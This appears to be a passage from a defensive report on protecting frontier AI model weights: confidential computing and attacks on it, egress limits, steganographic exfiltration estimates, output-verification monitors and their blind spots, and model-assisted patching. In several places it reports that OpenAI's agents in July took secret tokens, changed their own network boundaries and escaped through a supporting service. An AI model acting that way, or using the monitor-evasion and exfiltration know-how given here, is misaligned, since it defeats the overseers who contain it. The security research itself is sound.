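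The hardware then puts the measurements into an attestation report and signs the report with a private key that it protects. The report also contains a new public key, whose matching private key exists only inside the enclave.

A separate key management service holds the key that decrypts the weights. It checks the signature on the enclave's attestation report and compares the measurements in the report with those of approved software. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the key with the enclave's public key and sends it, so only the enclave can decrypt it. If an intruder alters the loading program, its measurements change and the service doesn't send the key.

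The protection this gives depends partly on where the key service runs. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account can edit the rules and grant themselves the key without attacking any chip. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for services that stored secrets and controlled cloud permissions, which is the kind of access this attack would require.

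A laboratory can instead run the key service on its own machine, but it must then build the service securely itself. It can also run the service inside an enclave, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This should cause little inconvenience, since servers decrypt the weights mainly at start-up.

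### What the laboratory still has to trust

Confidential computing removes the need to trust the machine's operator and much of its software, but a laboratory still has to trust many other things.

| Component | What it has to do | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its memory encryption | Keep everything else out of the enclave | Reading weights or keys from memory |
| Security firmware | Measure the start-up correctly and guard the signing keys | False attestation reports |
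| Maker's keys and the signature algorithm | Make reports impossible to forge | Any computer passing as a genuine enclave |
| GPU, its firmware and its driver | Protect the weights after they arrive | Reading weights from GPU memory |
| Hypervisor, in designs that rely on it | Separate the enclave from other tenants | Escape from another tenant's machine, or forged reports |
| Loading program, with the operating system and libraries inside the enclave | Use the weights only to answer requests | An intruder inside the enclave |
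| Build system | Produce the program that reviewers approved | A backdoor with an approved fingerprint |
| Key service and everyone who can edit its rules | Release the key only to approved code | Decrypting the weights anywhere |
| Hardware suppliers and data centre staff | Deliver and keep the machines untampered | Physical attacks |

Attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If an approved program mishandles an unusual request, an attacker may be able to run commands inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. The hardware would then also hide the intruder from monitoring tools outside the enclave.

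When a laboratory replaces a faulty loading program, it also has to remove the old version from the key service's list of approved software. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation report and exploit the known flaw.

An inference enclave also does not protect copies made earlier. Training outside an enclave leaves readable weights, which the laboratory has to destroy once it has made the encrypted version. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the laboratory may want to keep the weights out of its own staff's reach from the start of training.

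### Three cheap attacks on memory encryption

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The new attacks need equipment costing $1,000 or less, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker class, though a hobbyist would still need physical access to the server.

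| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Motherboard and privileged control of the machine | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel |
| Equipment | Less than €50 | About $1,000 | Less than $1,000 |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |
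| What it exposed | Protected memory, which the attacker could also alter | An SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD enclave |
| Makers' reply | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Of the two DDR4 attacks, WireTap mainly breaches the secrecy of protected data and Battering RAM mainly its integrity, according to a comparison quoted in The Hacker News (2025). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) cites an account that says TEE.fail takes three minutes.

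*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processors' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. An older Intel design for personal computers changed the ciphertext with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Dropping it helped raise the memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues, and AI servers need the larger amount.

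A software update can't fix this. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026.

Intel and AMD don't treat the attacks as faults in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM.

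That position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers and trusts the cloud company's guards. It is much less useful to a frontier laboratory. RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves that resist physical attack, so these products don't meet that requirement by themselves. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of access, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

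None of the three attacks read model weights from a GPU. Stealing attestation keys is probably the greater danger to weights, because it can undermine machines the attacker never touches. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one fully updated Intel server to sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

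A key service that accepts any genuine-looking report could therefore send the key for the weights to an attacker's own machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from individual processors known to be in secure places, which is practical for a laboratory that knows every server in its buildings. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of those servers. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for machines.

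### Attacks through software alone

A model would need a person's help to install an interposer, but two attacks on AMD processors published in 2026 didn't require physical access.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title suggests, a machine could then appear to have secure, current firmware when it did not. An update can repair the flaws that exposed such a secret, but anyone who has already copied the secret will still have it.

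The other attack, Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware notes that it exploited motherboard firmware that AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. AMD therefore can't call this attack out of scope the way it did the interposer attacks.

These attacks are closer to what current models do well, since both combined flaws in low-level software. Someone who develops one can also reuse it on many similar machines, whereas an interposer has to be installed in each machine.

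### Gaps in current AI chips

The *SL5 Standard* aims to protect weights on an AI chip even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips fall short of this aim. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the server's main processor, so an attack that defeats the enclave, as TEE.fail does, also weakens the GPU's protection.

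According to *CloakLM*, Nvidia's confidential computing controls who may read GPU memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because encryption would slow down every calculation. Someone who could probe the memory chips directly might recover the weights. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory, possibly with a mechanism that erases the data when it detects an intrusion.

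Today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which infer data from signals such as a chip's power use, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts. Independent researchers have trouble checking this because the hardware designs are secret.

Another gap exists even if a chip runs only approved code. An intruder who controls the server might arrange approved operations in an order that moves the weights out, although each operation is harmless on its own. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and found no defence against it in current products. They suggest two:

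- The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this, and also removes the main processor from the list of trusted components.
- The laboratory could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. It wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but its own software would become more complicated.

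The task force doesn't know whether either method would work for training or for research into a model's inner workings, which needs flexible access to the weights. It also doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Large systems are harder to protect than single chips. *CloakLM* describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which covers a full rack, as the largest protected domain. A rack can run a model of a few terabytes, but training a frontier model takes many racks, and the protection doesn't cover the network between them. If even one machine lacks the protection, the weights are no longer protected throughout the system.

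Confidential computing also adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times, according to work that *CloakLM* cites, and most inference runs without it. In a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 18 per cent of organisations were using the technology in production and 57 per cent were piloting it, VentureBeat reports. The survey wasn't limited to AI laboratories, so it is weak evidence of how many laboratories protect their weights this way.

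### Three other designs

RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centres works from the building down to the circuits. It divides the site into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A diode leading into the area with the weights can't carry them out, but the model's answers still have to leave, so some path must lead outwards. RAND wants mathematical proof that the protocols for crossing between parts work as specified. If those protocols fail, a cap on outgoing data could limit how much escapes.

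In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide deck from March, Comer and Young (2026) listed the steps in running an AI data centre and then cut as many steps and features as they could. The resulting design is far from an ordinary data centre, with special-purpose equipment, fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and a service that can tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

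RAND says its proposed data centres could be built today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. It proposes the data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A secure weight module would put a similar boundary around hardware. Banks and cloud companies already use small tamper-resistant devices that hold a secret key and sign or decrypt data without releasing the key. A weight module would keep a model's weights inside in the same way, taking in a prompt and returning an answer. But a signing key fits on a tiny chip, while a frontier model needs a rack of accelerators with power, cooling and occasional repairs. Engineers would have to let technicians replace a failed part without giving them access to the weights.

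Nobody has announced a working module for a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues present it as a project for the field, based on the views of more than 20 experts. The experts ranked the module eighth in importance, confidential computing fourth and formal verification ninth. None of the three was among their six most cost-effective priorities, which were mostly guidance, planning and information sharing, and these are much cheaper than new hardware.

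*CloakLM* needs no new hardware. It leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them across GPU memory and changes the order in which the server loads them, so that a raw copy contains the pieces in the wrong order. It also fills the connection between the CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

The researchers tested the defense on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

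Answers did not take measurably longer, but the traffic added 9.1 seconds to start-up for the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-weight one. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, or less if its GPUs could load in parallel. Each memory reshuffle took roughly another 1.5 seconds per GPU.

The numbers make these tests look like stronger evidence than they are. The researchers used existing attacks rather than designing one to defeat *CloakLM*, and they simulated the attack that taps the connection. They say *CloakLM* is meant to make theft harder, and they expect determined attackers to adapt.

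| Design | Status | Measured cost | Main thing it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale | About 10 to 20 per cent more delay | Chips, firmware and all code in the enclave |
| SL5-grade AI chips | Requirements and research designs | No commercial product to measure | The AI chip and its signed code |
| RAND's data centre | Proposal | No working site to measure | A small set of purpose-built components |
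| Secure weight module | Proposal | No working module to measure | The module's hardware and internal code |
| *CloakLM* | Working research software | 9 to 36 seconds more loading time in tests | The server's entire software |

### How much code each design trusts

A system's trusted code is all the code in which a single flaw could expose the weights. *CloakLM* adds only about 300 lines, but they run on a server that the laboratory already has to trust completely. An attacker who takes over the operating system, as OpenAI's agents did in July, can locate each piece of the weights. *CloakLM* is useful against someone who can copy memory from outside the server, and it could complement confidential computing by making unencrypted GPU memory harder to interpret.

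Confidential computing reduces the amount of code a laboratory has to trust, by an amount that depends on what the laboratory puts inside the enclave. The easiest method is to treat a whole virtual machine as the enclave, but then the laboratory usually has to trust the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and large AI libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty software image, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing those. If only the GPU can decrypt the weights, the program on the main processor just passes along data it can't read, so it doesn't need to run in an enclave.

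RAND's design would probably require trusting the least code, because it leaves out features from the beginning and calls for formal proofs of critical parts. A weight module's trusted code could be similarly small, but only if its designers don't include a general-purpose operating system.

A design with more trusted code is likely to have more flaws. As a rough estimate, at OpenSSL's rate of about one known vulnerability per thousand added lines, a design with 10,000 trusted lines would have about ten flaws, and one with 10 million would have about 10,000. If defenders fixed 95 per cent of them, the small system would have half a flaw left on average, and the large one would have 500. A thief needs only one usable flaw, although many of those left would be useless to them.

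When finding and exploiting a flaw took months of expert work, a laboratory could hope that few attackers would find the 500 flaws. That hope is much weaker now that models have written working exploits in tests for a few hundred dollars each. In a small system, defenders have a realistic chance of finding every serious flaw, or of proving that certain kinds are absent.

Each change to the trusted code can introduce a flaw and may require a new proof. A program that loads weights can be written to work with many models, so a laboratory may be able to release a new model without changing the trusted code. This would make RAND's fixed software less restrictive than it first appears, although a model with a new architecture might still need changes.

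Trusting only a small amount of software doesn't guarantee safety. The firmware that protects a processor's attestation keys is tiny compared with Linux, yet researchers got past it on EPYC Milan. The interposers defeated memory encryption without exploiting any flaw in the enclave's code. Even laboratories that trust very little software therefore need guarded buildings and hardware they have checked for tampering.

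## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

An intruder who has defeated every protection on a server still has to get the weights out of the data centre. The size of the model helps the defender, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes while a page of text takes about three kilobytes. An egress limit caps how much data may leave the data centre in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever flaw they used to get in. The limit still works after an intruder has taken over the server, even if nobody has noticed.

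Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, examines the idea in detail. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a roughly 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

### How long a theft would take

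The defender's basic estimate is

T = S / R,

where S is the size of the weights, R is the permitted outgoing rate and T is the time needed to copy them. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, gives a simple case: at one gigabyte a day, two terabytes of weights take 2,000 days.

T must be longer than the time defenders need to notice and stop an intruder. If OpenAI's agents had been trying to steal weights, a one-day delay would have been enough on 19 July, when responders began stopping them within hours of the first alert, but not in the earlier compromise of the package service, which took nine days to discover.

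A company can't set R below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about the research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. With only a limit in place, stealing the weights would then take about a day. A commenter put the model's size and the daily text from a single data centre at 1 to 10 terabytes each. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a popular service's daily text output is about the size of its model.

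An attacker who used the whole connection would crowd out the answers going to customers, and the company would soon notice. To stay hidden, the attacker can use only a small part of the connection.

### What compression changes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates how long such a hidden theft would take. Its attacker controls an inference server and can read the weights, but has nobody inside the building. The defender checks that outgoing traffic has the expected format, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake accounts. Hiding data in ordinary-looking content is called steganography. The attacker's rate is

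R = E × N × s,

where E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The researchers assumed 240,000 bits per user, or about ten pages of text. They allowed the attacker 200,000 accounts, 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of one tenth. This gives 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. Their model, which resembles GPT-4, has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, so

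T = (2.88 × 10¹³) / (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days.

The attacker would need most of that time because they have to hide. All 100 million users together would receive three terabytes a day, and an attacker who could use all of that traffic would need only 1.2 days to copy out the weights.

Compression shortens the estimate by reducing S. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they stop before the model becomes slow or inaccurate. A thief can go further, then repair the damage with extra training. The researchers tested this on small open models. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its developer had used. The compressed model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original scored 56.5 per cent, and guessing would score about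 25 per cent. The file was about 14 times smaller, which the paper rounds up to 16.

For their time estimates, the researchers assumed 32-fold compression. The table applies their formula to each kind of service they considered.

| What the average user receives each day | Time to steal the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
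| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The researchers also assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. For the text-only service, compression then raises the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2 to 83 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. At 1 per cent a day, the attacker's chance with compression would be 15 per cent.

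The 32-fold figure slightly exceeds the strongest compression in the MMLU tests, which was about 28-fold and lowered the small model's score to 48.4 per cent. With 14-fold compression, the text-only theft would take 431 days. Compression did more damage to a model with seven billion weights, whose score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent after only sevenfold compression, but that model received a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that one with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. For that model, however, they measured only the error in the weights, not whether it could still answer questions.

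A laboratory should still base its limit on the compressed size. At 14-fold compression, the 3.6 terabytes in this example become about 260 gigabytes. To make the theft take at least 90 days, the laboratory would have to cap all outgoing data at 2.9 gigabytes a day. That may be feasible for an unreleased model with a few hundred internal users, but not for a public chatbot.

The researchers also tested three defences that alter the weights:

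- Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.
- Rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, is meant to stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. The researchers managed to undo this for one layer of a model, but found it much harder for a whole model.
- A forensic watermark hides a record of when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training.

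The researchers favour the watermark because it works and needs few resources. It could show which site the weights were stolen from, though it can't prevent the theft. The researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and heavy compression might damage it even if nobody tried.

### Sending less text

A laboratory can set a lower limit on outgoing data if it compresses the model's answers before they leave. Greenblatt proposed putting a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft the laboratory could accept, on each side of the boundary. The weaker model predicts the text, so the protected server only has to send corrections to the prediction.

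In tests on real chatbot conversations, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reduced text to 18 per cent of its size this way, and to 9 per cent with versions of the weaker model adapted to particular topics. In the one-terabyte example, compression to 9 per cent would extend the theft from one day to about 11. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly reduced mathematics and coding answers to about 3 per cent of their size, but changed the wording.

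The most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the larger Claude Opus answers each with one bit. The method closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, so it isn't reliable enough for customers.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

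Another approach is to reduce the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Karvonen suggested using a model to flag improbable text, but a careful attacker can hide data in natural sentences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a stricter check. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer. The company logs the prompt, seed and answer, and a separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If an intruder has changed tokens to carry data, some won't match the recomputed ones.

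Honest servers also produce mismatches, because chips round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next. In the researchers' experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens had more than one plausible outcome, and an attacker can hide data in those choices. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights 14-fold would reduce that to about two weeks.

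The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but its list of results and *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, a post about the work, give 0.01 per cent. Even the lower rate would produce many false alarms at a service that generates trillions of tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines evidence from many answers. Its monitor learns how often honest answers contain mismatches and how large they are. The monitor's suspicion score rises when mismatches become more common than in honest answers. The alarm is set so that the chance of it ever going off falsely is at most 1 per cent, as long as honest traffic doesn't change.

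They tested the monitor on four open models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it caught every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. For comparison, they turned the 2025 method into an alarm that goes off at the first highly suspicious token, but it missed all of these attacks and went off on all the honest traffic.

An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens where an honest mismatch is likely. The monitor still caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B that hid at least 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers at that rate. Even at slightly higher rates, it caught almost none on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Those two models produced more honest mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't conclude that the design caused the poor detection,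 but many large models share it, so a laboratory would have to test the monitor on its own models.

These undetected leaks are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, the price a commenter on the post used, the attacker would pay about $6.7 billion. Compressing the weights 14-fold would reduce this to about $480 million, which is within the $1 billion budget of the strongest attackers RAND describes. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so this kind of monitoring can't protect keys.

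The check also depends on the verification server and the logs being secure, and on the attacker not knowing which answers the server will recompute. It doesn't cover data hidden outside the text, for example in the timing of messages.

### Where limits fail

Images, voice and video need so much outgoing traffic that a limit offers little protection. A laboratory can reduce the problem by producing them on separate servers. The server with the main model's weights then only needs to send text to those servers, so its limit can stay low.

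A service that runs at many sites has a similar weakness. If each of n sites has its own limit R, and an attacker takes a different part of the weights from each, the time needed to steal all the weights falls to S / (nR). With ten sites, a 90-day delay becomes nine days. The laboratory therefore has to set its limits based on the combined rate across all sites.

Laboratories also legitimately move whole copies of the weights, such as from a training site to the data centres that serve customers. A fast link for this purpose would give an intruder a way around the limit. The *SL5 Standard* requires any transfer above a weight enclave's limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a laboratory could still train one model across several sites by carrying each day's updates between them on such disks.

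A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with one entrance, where guards search and scan everyone on the way out and no equipment ever leaves. Insiders who can raise the limit or approve an export are also a risk, so those actions should require a second person's consent.

A rate limit doesn't protect small files either. Some customised models consist of a public model plus a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. One small research team was estimated to use 0.7 gigabytes a day, and at that rate an add-on could leave in between 20 minutes and seven hours, depending on its size. An intruder might also secretly run the model on the laboratory's own chips without removing the weights. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than theft but still dangerous.

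### Why the limit needs its own hardware

An intruder with administrator access or the right stolen credentials can remove a software-enforced limit, much as OpenAI's agents changed their own network boundaries in July.

A separate device on the outgoing cable avoids this problem if it takes no commands from the cluster. It only has to count outgoing data and block it at the limit, so it needs very little code and no decryption. *Prevent Exfiltration*, a control in the *SL5 Standard*, requires a hardware cap of this kind in case every other measure fails. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't. It also suggests ways to send less, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers.

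Greenblatt would add cables that physically can't carry data quickly, and several independent monitors. Some of the monitors would use differently manufactured parts in case one contains a backdoor. One-way links for incoming data would leave fewer cables to watch. Whoever installs the device would still have to guard it, since anyone who can reach it could bypass it with another cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a more ambitious gateway device. It would record a cluster's traffic for later checking and process outgoing data to remove places where someone could hide a message. The device is mainly meant to let parties who don't trust each other verify how a cluster is used, but both functions would also help against weight theft.

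Monitoring equipment at the boundary should be cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note, estimates that taps, devices that copy network traffic, would add less than 0.01 per cent to a data centre's upfront cost if placed on its links to the outside world. Covering the much heavier traffic inside would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of such taps.

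### What laboratories have made public

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company hoped to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, so it evidently didn't think they were that low yet. It also said introducing the controls had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

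Anthropic's accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the controls experimental and a step towards possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. They were part of a security standard that didn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The report doesn't give the permitted rate or say whether separate hardware enforces it, so outsiders can't calculate T for Anthropic's models.

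Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, also co-wrote the two papers on checking outputs and the one on compressing text. This shows that the company is interested in these methods, but not that it uses them. OpenAI tightened its network rules after the July incidents, but the changes it has described control which connections its tests can make, not how much data can leave.

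## Using models to find and repair flaws first

Limiting outgoing data gives defenders time after an intruder has got in. Defenders can also use models to find and repair the flaws that would let an intruder in. A laboratory has its own source code, can change the system, and often has a stronger model than its attackers. If engineers can't repair a component quickly, they can switch off the faulty feature, disconnect the service or replace the component.

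Models have already helped Mozilla find and fix many flaws in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

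An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed or haven't yet repaired. Patches also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Anthropic uses Claude to spot repairs that open-source maintainers make without announcing them. An attacker could use a model in the same way to find flaws that still exist on unpatched machines.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the patch.

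Some equipment can't be patched. Intel, for example, can't change the memory encryption of processors it has already sold. Owners of this equipment can only add protections around it, such as guards or a separate network.

### What Project Glasswing has found and repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. These totals don't show how many of the flaws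 were repaired.

Anthropic has published more detail about its own scans of open-source software. The table shows their status on 2 November, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
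| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review, so up to 4,147 confirmed flaws may not have reached a maintainer. Anthropic attributes this backlog to limited capacity.

People are the bottleneck at every stage. Six security firms reproduce the findings and write reports, and then maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to write and test the repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average necessarily excluded flaws that were still unpatched. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programmes that accept bug reports, including curl's, to a similar backlog.

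Anthropic now sends most of its reports without outside review, so maintainers have to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same findings. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding what to repair first.

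In November, Garrity counted only 217 repairs, using a more detailed ledger that Anthropic also publishes. His count is probably too low, since he has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But even 629 repairs are less than 2 per cent of the candidates.

Companies that search their own code fix flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these companies were faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. A laboratory can gain some of the same speed by repairing its own copy of an open-source component before the maintainer does. It then has to maintain that copy, and it may introduce a new flaw, as Debian did when it altered OpenSSL.

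A model that writes the repair can make the same kind of mistake. The Hacker News quotes a finding that roughly 44 per cent of AI code generation tasks produced risky code. The figure covers programming in general, so it doesn't show how often models write flawed security patches, but it is a good reason to test each patch before installing it.

### How fast organisations patch and attackers strike

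A repair protects users only once they install it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. According to CyberScoop, the median time to fully patch such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and the share that organisations fully patched fell from 38 per cent to 26. The median organisation also had about 50 per cent more of these flaws to patch. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. His company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion patching records for the study.

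Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. In cases studied by Google's security firm Mandiant, exploitation began on average seven days before the patch in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018, it began 63 days after the patch (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

Patching can still help when the average is negative, because a few zero-days that attackers used for months can greatly lower the average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 495 flaws newly recorded as exploited in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 23 per cent of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. More than 60 per cent had been public for over a month before the first known attack, so prompt patching could have prevented many of those attacks.

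However, the time available to repair flaws is shrinking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Together with the smaller share of immediate attacks, this suggests that attackers have improved more at exploiting published flaws quickly than at finding new ones first. Models could be one reason, but the figures don't establish that. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and organisational failures, not to AI.

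For a laboratory, 43 days is far too long. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine through a published Linux flaw that nobody had patched on it. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days, so a laboratory that repairs a serious flaw should also check whether anyone has used it.

### Models as testers and investigators

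After the July incidents, OpenAI began developing tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly. OpenAI says the tests will cover software components, supporting services and configuration, instead of relying only on checks of individual systems. This is sensible because the agents escaped through a supporting service. OpenAI's existing security teams are running the first assessments, and the company wants agents to take over more of the work. It has not published how many flaws the tests have found.

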